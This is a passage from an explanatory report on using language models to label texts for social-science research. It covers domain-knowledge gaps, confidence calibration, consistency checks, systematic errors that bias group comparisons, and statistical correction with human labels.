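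The detailed results only partly support the explanation that the models didn't know enough about the cultures, because scores differed between features within the same set of texts. The best models had an F1 above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually describe outright. They scored below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and emotional arousal, which a reader has to infer.

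Features with several possible values were also much harder than yes-or-no features. When a feature was present, the odds of a correct answer were 90 percent lower if the model had to choose among several options. Longer texts lowered the scores slightly.

Region had a small effect. F1 was about 0.04 lower for texts from Oceania than for other regions, which could reflect a lack of knowledge about the region. But the one model with web access did no better overall than the others, and it did best on European texts. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the model also differed from the others in other ways, and a web search doesn't always find the right background.

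People also found some of the features hard. For singing in unison, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.92 and the best model had an F1 of 0.75. For moving in unison more generally, the annotators' kappa was only 0.25, and the models also did badly. Across the six features, human agreement and the models' F1 correlated at 0.61. Six features are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that vague definitions cause some of the errors that seem to come from missing domain knowledge.

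The evidence that models lack knowledge is clearer for dialects and historical periods. On grammatical features of Indian English, the best chatbot of 2026 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 had in 2023. The small open model that did well on "-ing" clauses in Tichý and colleagues' tests was much worse at telling singular from plural in Old English. Grammatical number has a fairly clear definition, so the model probably did worse because it lacked knowledge of Old English.

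The evidence on other modern languages is mixed. Goodall and colleagues cite warnings about errors and bias in labels for non-English texts. They also cite a study in which GPT models did about as well as human annotators on political texts, some of them in other languages.

### Supplying what is missing

Researchers can test directly whether a model lacks the knowledge a task requires by adding that knowledge to the prompt. If the score rises, the model could do the task but lacked the information, whereas a score that stays low probably has another cause.

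Çelebi and Penczynski ran a test of this kind. One of their tasks was to decide whether a message contained a promise, which most people could do without training. The other two were to identify an author's level of strategic thinking, a technical idea from game theory. A level-0 player doesn't think about what other players will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy.

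| Task | One-line instructions | Full codebook | Codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

On strategic thinking, the codebook raised accuracy by more than 30 points, and longer reasoning couldn't replace it. With one-line instructions, a high reasoning setting lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 points on the coordination games. Once GPT-5.4 had the full codebook, extra reasoning made no significant difference on either task.

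The codebook made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy on promises, but adding 21 examples to the codebook raised accuracy by 14 points. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the codebook's small effect to GPT-5.4's existing knowledge of the concept. Presumably, neither this general knowledge nor the written definitions were enough to tell where these annotators drew the line between a promise and empty talk.

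The promise and voting-game tasks look alike because both ask for a label on a short chat message from an experiment. With one-line instructions, GPT-5.4 was 26 points more accurate on promises than on the voting game, but with the full codebook it was 7 points less accurate on promises. How much the prompt explains can therefore change which task is harder for a model.

The test doesn't completely separate the causes, because a full codebook contains both definitions and theory, and a higher score could come from either. Çelebi and Penczynski also varied the two separately, and found that the theory helped a lot when the category definitions were missing but added little when they were included. So for a technical concept, explaining the theory and stating the definition have much the same effect, and it may not be possible to tell which of them the model lacked.

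A low score after adding domain knowledge is even harder to interpret, because some models can't use it. The large Qwen model's accuracy on promises fell from 70.5 to 66.2 percent when it got the full codebook. On the voting game, the smaller models did best with the category definitions and little or no background. A researcher who tested only a small model might wrongly conclude that a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem.

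Several changes to the prompt together are more informative than one.

| What the researcher does | Result | Likely cause of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the prompt without changing its content | Many labels change | Sensitivity to wording |
| Adds the codebook's definition | The score rises | The model was using another definition |
| Adds background that a specialist would know | The score rises further | Missing knowledge |
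| Adds labelled examples | The score rises after the codebook has stopped helping | Annotators applied a rule that the codebook doesn't state |
| Gives the same prompt to trained people | They do badly too | The codebook, the texts or the gold labels |

The researcher should add the pieces in more than one order, because whichever comes first gets the credit for any information they share. A version with irrelevant text of the same length helps control for prompt length. In Çelebi and Penczynski's tests, such text didn't affect GPT-5.4.

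This approach would suit the low empathy scores, since RoBERTa-large's results showed that the labels are learnable. The 2026 chatbots were given only the benchmark's original prompt. A researcher could first add the full definition of exploration and then a few labelled replies. A large gain from the definition would mean that the chatbots had applied the wrong definition, while a gain only from the examples would suggest that the annotators used distinctions missing from the codebook.

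## Can weak tasks be spotted in advance?

Finding out why a model does badly on a task takes labelled texts, so the researcher has to do much of the work that the model was supposed to save. Predicting which tasks will go badly would take less work, and Asirvatham and colleagues think that researchers can often do it. If so, researchers could label the doubtful tasks by hand and leave the rest to the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on the adoption of AI, gives this foresight a central role, because a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

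A researcher deciding whether to use a model at all needs a warning sign that distinguishes tasks the model does well from those it does badly. A sign that picks out doubtful texts within a task might be useless for this.

### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people form expectations about a language model. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and a set of hard reasoning problems.

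For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. BERT could learn to predict when they would. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it picked out the one that did about 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Some inferences that seemed reasonable were wrong. Llama 2 70B, an open model, correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend, which made people more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out which of two short scenarios described something clearly immoral. It also correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then failed on an almost identically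 worded question.

Mistakes like these can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model will be right every time the user relies on it, while the second will be right only two-thirds of the time.

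Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, when each mistake counted 99 times as heavily as a success, to represent someone who would use a model only if at least 99 percent sure of its answer.

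The highest score in that setting was 0.392, and the scores came from only 500 sampled question pairs, so GPT-4's last place could be due to chance. The scores are more informative about people's expectations. With mistakes weighted so heavily, the score is almost equal to 1 minus the average probability people gave a model of being right on the questions it got wrong. That probability was slightly over 60 percent for all eight models. This is a harsh test of human judgement, because one answer to a question on another subject is very little evidence. But researchers who trust a model because it did well on a different task make the same kind of inference.

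Two other studies suggest why people get this wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Someone who finds politeness and empathy about equally easy to judge may assume that a model will judge both about equally well.

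Experts have made similar mistakes about annotation. Ziems and colleagues expected a good score on politeness to indicate a broader grasp of conversational norms, but the low empathy scores don't support this. Before testing, Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev's confidence would be unusually misleading on Indian English, but it was more reliable there than on most comparable tasks.

### The consultants' experiment

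The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported in 2023 and later published in *Organization Science* as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

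The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks inside the frontier, which involved developing a new product and ranged from creative to analytical. The others worked on a single business problem that the researchers had chosen to be outside the frontier. They had to combine figures with interviews of customers and company staff. Within each half, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

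| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the frontier** | | | |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Outside the frontier** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without it. On the business problem, they were wrong more often than those without it, even though the problem resembled their everyday work. Consultants who also received an introduction to prompting were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who had only GPT-4, although this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

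For a social scientist, the most important finding may be that consultants who used GPT-4 gave more wrong answers, yet their write-ups scored higher for coherence. A chatbot's explanations for its labels may likewise seem sensible when the labels are wrong, and so falsely reassure someone who reads them.

The experiment is a limited test of whether people can spot weak tasks in advance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't ask the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail, so their overreliance is indirect evidence that they couldn't. The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, so it can't show how common such tasks are. Its designers did find a task that GPT-4 was bad at, so at least some people could identify one.

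GPT-4 is also long outdated, and current models might well solve the business problem. That would expand what AI can do, but its performance might still be uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, concludes that AI has passed expert level on many well-specified tasks but that the frontier is still jagged. It lists calibration, or knowing how likely one is to be right, among the advantages people still have.

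### The model's own confidence

If a model's confidence were lower when it was likely to be wrong, researchers could use it to spot weak tasks. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki asked each of their 19 chatbots to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every label. For Jev, they instead used the probability it calculates for each label.

They measured how far confidence and accuracy differed with the expected calibration error. The calculation sorts texts into groups by stated confidence (15 groups in this case), then compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

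calibration error = sum over groups of (share of texts in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model labels 60 texts with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 percent right, then labels 40 texts with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 60 percent right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

The best chatbots did well by this measure. Claude Opus 5 had a median calibration error of 0.066 over the 15 main tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.073 and Claude Sonnet 5 with 0.075. Jev's median was 0.157, and the other 16 chatbots ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. The more accurate chatbots weren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median score for its labels but a calibration error of 0.189.

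Researchers could spot a model's weak tasks from its average confidence if it had no calibration error on any task, because its average confidence on each task would equal its accuracy. But a low median calibration error across tasks doesn't rule out a large error on one of them. On empathy, Jev gave 78 percent of the replies a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3 percent of those labels were correct, compared with 37.1 percent for all the replies. High confidence was therefore almost no sign that a label was correct.

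Claude Opus 5, the best-calibrated chatbot at the median, was nearly as misleading on this task. The table compares empathy with four tasks on which it did better. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, which gives the upper limits in the last column. (For empathy, another of the reported measures, the Brier score, implies that average confidence was close to the limit.)

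| Task | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology of news articles | 0.79 | 0.03 | At most 0.82 |
| Role of a comment in a Reddit discussion | 0.70 | 0.05 | At most 0.75 |
| Ideology of sentences | 0.60 | 0.14 | At most 0.74 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.60 | 0.11 | At most 0.70 |
| Empathy | 0.39 | 0.51 | About 0.90 |

Ranking these five tasks by Opus 5's confidence would have put empathy first, although it was by far the worst. Every chatbot in the study had the same problem, with calibration errors on empathy between 0.48 and 0.64. Lowering all of a model's confidence scores by a fixed rule might improve its average calibration, but empathy would still rank first.

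Confidence is much better at ranking texts within a task. On the median task, 81.5 percent of the labels to which Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, compared with 61 percent of all its labels. To save money, Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and passed the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56 percent as much as using Gemini alone, and median accuracy was 67.4 percent, compared with Gemini's 67.8 percent.

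Even so, labels with the same confidence can be much more accurate on one task than on another. Among Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy was 97.5 percent for figurative language and 61.1 percent for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. Anyone who wants to discard low-confidence labels therefore has to use human labels to set a separate cutoff for each task.

Stated confidence may be even less useful for rating long texts. Boustanifar and Mansouri used seven models to score earnings calls, and the models' reported confidence values were tightly clustered. When the researchers compared only scores for which both models in a pair reported high confidence, agreement did not improve.

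### Repeated answers

Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times, with a setting that lets some randomness into its answers. They took the most common label as the final one and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = number of answers that match the most common label / number of answers

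If six of seven answers are "populist", the score is 6/7, or 0.86. A text on which all the answers agree scores 1.

Over the 27 tasks, accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher on texts that GPT-4 labelled the same way every time than on the others. Consistency is therefore a good way to choose which texts a person should review. But 85.1 percent of texts were perfectly consistent, and they included many of the errors. If overall accuracy was about 0.855, the average over the tasks, it must have been about 0.88 on the consistent texts and 0.69 on the rest. About two-thirds of all errors would then be on consistent texts, and a review of only the inconsistent ones would miss them.

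Repeating a question reveals errors only if the model was undecided. Suppose a model gives one label a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Seven independent answers will all agree about 3 percent of the time, so the text will almost certainly stand out. Now suppose the model misreads the definition of "empathy" as warmth. It may give the wrong label for a warm reply without questions a probability of 0.99. All seven answers will then be the same wrong label about 93 percent of the time, because repeating the question doesn't test whether the model is using the right definition.

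A model can fail a whole task in this way. If its definition differs from the codebook's, its answers may be very consistent on the texts where the two conflict. High average consistency is therefore not evidence that the task is safe to give to the model.

Comparing several models is a somewhat stronger test, because they may not all misread the definition in the same way. For political risk in earnings calls, disagreement between models revealed that they had interpreted the same prompt differently. But models can agree for the wrong reasons. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the models agreed most about sentiment, yet their combined scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. The word lists may be the worse measure, but the models' agreement doesn't show which is better.

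### Agreement among human annotators

Researchers often know how well human annotators agreed on a task, or can find out with a small sample. It seems natural to expect models to do badly where people disagree. Goodall and colleagues' study of ritual descriptions offers some support for this, since models tended to score higher on features that people agreed about, but it compared only six features.

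Baumann and colleagues, however, found no correlation between how much people agreed with each other on a task and the risk that a model's labels would lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. Even tasks on which people agreed almost perfectly could lead to wrong conclusions.

Despite this result, human agreement may still be related to the accuracy of a model's labels. Whether a conclusion changes also depends on the size of the effect being studied, and a few labelling errors can make a barely significant effect insignificant. Published tasks may also have fairly similar levels of agreement, because researchers tend to drop or revise tasks that annotators can't agree on. That would make any correlation harder to find.

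Low agreement between human annotators is still a useful warning, mainly of problems with the codebook. High agreement shows that trained people can follow the codebook, but a model may not. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' annotators agreed about equally well on political content and on exemplars, but the chatbots were good at finding only the political content.

### Rating what a task demands

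Simple features of a task have not been very informative so far. Ibrahim and Zaki examined whether five features could explain why Jev trailed the best chatbot by more on some tasks than on others: the number of labels, how evenly the texts were spread among them, the length of the texts, the type of task, and how difficult the task had been for the trained RoBERTa model. None clearly predicted the gap. But with only 15 tasks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The gap between two systems can also be small on a task that is hard for both.

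A more ambitious approach is to rate what each question requires and compare that with what a model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, knowledge of fields such as the social sciences, and other sources of difficulty such as the amount of material. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics.

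A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2, and its spare ability on the third scale doesn't make up for the difference.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models on them. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They also rated how hard each question was to guess, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

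The table shows how often a prediction method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, averaged over the 15 models. Guessing would score 0.50, and so would using a model's average accuracy, because it gives the same prediction for every question.

| Predicting success on | Demand ratings | Language model reading the question |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
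| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The program scored 0.81 on new tasks, which is impressive because it had seen no questions from them. The new benchmarks are closer to the situation of a researcher with an unusual codebook, and on them the program ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop was larger for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their collection having too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

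These scores also mix two kinds of success. A program can earn a high score by telling easy questions from hard ones within a task, by telling easy tasks from hard ones, or both. A researcher choosing between tasks needs the second kind reported separately, for instance by comparing predicted and actual accuracy on each new task.

The method also has the least support in social science. The scale for social-science knowledge was the worst at separating the questions that models got right from those they got wrong. Only about 300 questions required understanding other people's minds. Most of the benchmark questions have a settled answer, and no scale measures how far a codebook's definition departs from everyday usage. A short reply on a peer-support site would probably get low ratings for reasoning and specialist knowledge, so the method might well predict success on the empathy task.

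### A small pilot instead

Once researchers have reason to trust a model on a task, they can use its stated confidence and repeated answers to decide which texts to review first. Neither can show whether the model deserves that trust. Demand ratings might eventually do so, but researchers would first have to test them on codebooks like those social scientists use.

For now, a small number of human labels is a better way to find the worst tasks. Suppose a researcher labels 30 randomly chosen replies from the empathy task and will continue with a chatbot only if it gets at least 18 right. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 0.38 would pass about 1 percent of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 0.80 would pass more than 99 percent of the time. The replies need to be chosen at random because a pilot limited to those on which the chatbot was unsure would leave out the confident mistakes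 that made empathy so hard to recognise as a weak task.

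## Is a good score on the task itself enough?

Even a chatbot that passes a full check on the researcher's own texts can lead a study to the wrong conclusion. Researchers usually use the labels to compare groups or run a regression, and a score averaged over all texts doesn't show whether the mistakes fall evenly across the groups.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 20 percent of each party's speeches are populist. One model finds 75 percent of each party's populist speeches. Another finds 90 percent of party A's and 60 percent of party B's. Neither model labels any non-populist speech as populist.

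| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Measured populism, party A | 15% | 18% |
| Measured populism, party B | 15% | 12% |

The two models have identical scores, but the second produces a 6-point gap between the parties where none exists. The gap would be highly significant in a standard test (p < 0.001).

The second model's error is systematic, meaning it is correlated with a variable under study, in this case party. Random errors in labels usually shrink the measured differences between groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that systematic errors can bias a result in any direction and even reverse its sign.

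### Three simulated annotators

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions, such as rashes, than an older drug. Three annotators each read the notes on 10,000 patients and recorded whether the notes mentioned a reaction. The true effect was 1.0 in log-odds, so the new drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
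|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of those to the older one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of those to the older one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators gave the closest estimate of the new drug's safety. The second annotator made the drug look much safer than it was, and the third made it look more dangerous. A researcher who chose an annotator by accuracy would have picked the third.

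Yang and Wang set these error rates themselves, so the simulation shows that a large bias is possible despite high accuracy, but not how common this is. They also tested whether real models with similar scores make different mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, pairs of top models (those scoring above 60 percent) gave different answers to between 16 and 38 percent of the questions. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the range was 17 to 32 percent.

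If two models each got 70 percent of the questions right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would give different answers to at least 42 percent of the questions. The top models therefore probably shared many mistakes. Exam questions also don't come from groups that a researcher wants to compare.

### Published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang then repeated the analyses of two published studies, using labels from eight open models in place of the human ones. The first was a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 first- and second-graders in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the children's argumentative essays, and the lessons raised scores on the social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44.

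All eight models also found a significant benefit, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random disagreement with the human raters could explain some of this shrinkage. If it explained all of it, the models that agreed most closely with the raters should have produced the largest estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.73, but its estimate was modest. Google's Gemma 3 27B produced the largest estimate, with a correlation of 0.65.

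The second study concerned economic news on Russian state television. Crowdworkers had recorded whether each news fragment attributed events to Russian officials. The study originally found that officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to be presented as the cause of good news than of bad news. Some models, including gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result. Two of the eight, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, found the opposite, that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news than credited for good news.

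Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, so a good result in one study did not ensure a good result in the next. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, which suggests that they used different definitions of "attributed". The crowdworkers' labels may also be wrong.

Running several models would have exposed the problem with the Russian news, but it doesn't always work. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared the incivility of tweets by Republican and Democratic legislators in the United States. According to the human labels, Republicans were less uncivil. They then tried five models, including GPT-5.5, each with and without labelled examples. All ten set-ups made Republicans look more uncivil, and eight of the differences were statistically significant.

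The chatbots agreed because they made many of the same mistakes. When the five best set-ups were compared in pairs, both got wrong an average of 52 percent of the tweets that at least one got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 13 percent.

A validation check would have given some warning here, because none of the chatbots scored very well. The best model, RoBERTa trained on human labels, had a macro-F1 of 0.72, and its estimate was close to the human one. On two other datasets, about political threats in news articles and attacks in campaign advertisements, the best chatbots came close to the human result, but several others exaggerated it.

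### A check that misses the problem

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a case with better scores. A small language model with 7 billion parameters labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs. The labels matched the employers' classification for about 92 percent of postings. Nearly every job the model flagged as remote was remote, so someone who checked only those postings would have judged the labels accurate.

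But the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and among otherwise similar postings, the ones it missed paid about 8 percent more than the ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Employers write longer postings for better-paid jobs, so the estimated pay gap was about 9 percent instead of 15 percent.

When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. More data would not have helped. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the postings, and none of the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value. These results come from one dataset and one small model, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer mentions in long postings.

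A researcher can look for systematic error by comparing the model's mistakes between groups in the validation sample. This works for large differences, but the sample is often too small to detect smaller ones. Suppose the corpus contains 5,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 20 percent of each party's speeches are populist. If a model finds 90 percent of party A's populist speeches and 80 percent of party B's, the measured shares would be 18 and 16 percent, a false gap that would be statistically significant. A validation sample of 500 speeches would contain only about 50 populist ones from each party, which gives roughly a 30 percent chance of detecting the difference in recall.

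### How often conclusions change

Baumann and colleagues measured this on the largest scale so far. From their 37 annotation tasks they built 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half the groupings were based on information in the original datasets, such as party or gender, and the rest on whether a text contained a certain keyword.

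They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then again with each model's labels. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion in any of these cases:

- Only the model's labels gave a significant difference (a false positive).
- Only the human labels gave one (a missed effect).
- Both gave one, but in opposite directions (a wrong sign).

The overall risk is

risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + wrong-sign rate) / 2

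The false-positive rate covers the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two rates cover the rest. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed effects | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong sign | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

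The best of the 18 models had a risk of about 31 percent, and the smallest did little better than random labels. Random labels rarely produce false positives because they are unrelated to the groups, so GPT-4o's much higher false-positive rate suggests that many of its errors were systematic. On several tasks, some models also did worse than simulated annotators that had the same F1 score but made purely random errors.

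The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent with some models for classifying ideology and frames (the angle from which a text presents an issue). A high score helped but did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, the risk was 50 percent despite an F1 of 0.93 (averaged over classes in proportion to their size). Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a significant effect, the estimated size of that effect was off by 40 percent on average.

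One objection to the definition of a wrong conclusion is that it depends on whether a result crosses the conventional threshold of p = 0.05. Suppose 127 of 500 texts in one group are positive and 100 of 500 in another. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.04. If a model misses three of the 127, the difference falls to 4.8 points and the p-value rises to 0.07. This would count as a missed effect, even though the model classified 997 of the 1,000 texts correctly and the estimate barely changed.

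The human labels can also be misleading. Some of the smaller datasets have only a few hundred texts, so a real difference may not reach significance even with perfect labels. If the difference were significant with a model's labels, that correct result would be counted as a false positive.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human-label results are estimates, but they found that the risk changed little when they allowed for that uncertainty. The risk was close to 70 percent for results near the significance threshold and remained substantial far from it. Still, the 31 percent figure is best read as the chance that a researcher would reach a different conclusion about significance. Outright reversals were much rarer, at about 4 percent of significant effects for GPT-4o.

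All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Within the study, larger models brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered the risk only from 37 to 32 percent.

The same data show how easily someone could cheat. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had none. For 68.3 percent of the hypotheses that did have one, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses without a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

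### Scores that nobody can check against human labels

Economists who study AI's effects on jobs often use "exposure" scores. A language model reads descriptions of the tasks in an occupation and judges whether AI could greatly reduce the time each one takes. Economists then regress outcomes such as employment or pay on these scores. Nobody can look up an occupation's true exposure, so the scores have no gold labels in the usual sense.

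Yin and colleagues compared leading models' ratings of how exposed jobs are to AI, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent of a job's tasks, depending on the model. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk, and another put 51 percent. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

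These differences carried over into estimates of AI's effect on the labour market. Estimates based on data about individuals varied 2.4-fold in size. Estimates for counties went from significantly negative with one model's scores to positive but not significant with another's. (The scores for earnings calls caused similar changes of sign in Boustanifar and Mansouri's regressions.)

The models' errors seem to be systematic. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimated how often each model misclassifies tasks under the same rubric. Claude 4.5 labelled most tasks that require AI built into other software as tasks a chatbot alone could speed up. Gemini 2.5 labelled 35 percent of them as not exposed. These rates are estimates because the true classes are unknown.

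Other studies found more agreement. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate tasks in British jobs. The models ranked jobs similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, although the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used a different rubric, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Different instructions may explain much of the contrast with Yin and colleagues' results.

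Henseke and colleagues found that the choice of model affected one of their conclusions but not another. They used each job's rank instead of its score because the ranks were more stable. With all nine models' ratings, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, although the decline had begun earlier. After they adjusted for remote work, job advertisements had a significant positive relation with exposure using seven models' ratings and a small negative one using the other two.

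### Correcting an estimate with human labels

When people can label some of the texts, a researcher can use their labels both to score the model and to correct the final estimate. Suppose a model labels 30 percent of 10,000 texts positive. People label a random sample of 500 from the 10,000 and find 24 percent positive, while the model labelled 29 percent of the same 500 positive.

Every false alarm adds one text to the model's count, and every miss removes one. Measuring both as shares of all texts, it is therefore always true that

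true share = model's share − (false alarms − misses)

The researcher knows that the model's share is 30 percent. The sample gives an estimate of the part in brackets, which is the amount by which the model overcounts:

corrected share = 30% − (29% − 24%) = 25%

The result is 1 percentage point higher than the 24 percent in the human labels. The model found a slightly smaller share of positives in the sample than in the whole corpus, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few positives.

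The model's share comes from all 10,000 texts, so the uncertainty lies in the estimated overcount. If *f* is the share of false alarms in the sample, *m* the share of misses and *n* the number of texts that people labelled, the standard error is

√[(f + m − (f − m)²) / n]

With 8 percent false alarms and 3 percent misses, the standard error is √[(0.11 − 0.0025) / 500], or about 1.5 points. The 95 percent margin is about 3 points.

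| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |
| Corrected, model wrong on 11% of texts | 25% | ±2.9 points |
| Corrected, model wrong on 25% of texts | 25% | ±4.4 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest margin of error, but calculating that margin assumes every label is right. The calculation also treats the 10,000 texts as a sample from a larger population. The corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone only if the model is accurate enough. In this example, the two are equally precise when the model mislabels about 18.5 percent of texts.

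Some versions of the method protect against a poor model by adjusting how much its labels count. The corrected share can also be written as

24% + w × (30% − 29%)

This gives 25 percent, as before, when the weight *w* is 1, and the human estimate when *w* is 0. The method in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* sets the weight based on the data.

The correction also removes systematic error, because the researcher can measure the overcount or undercount separately in each group. In the first example, the second model found 18 percent populism in party A and 12 percent in party B. A large enough sample of human labels would show that it undercounted by 2 points in A and by 8 in B, and adding those points back brings both to 20 percent.

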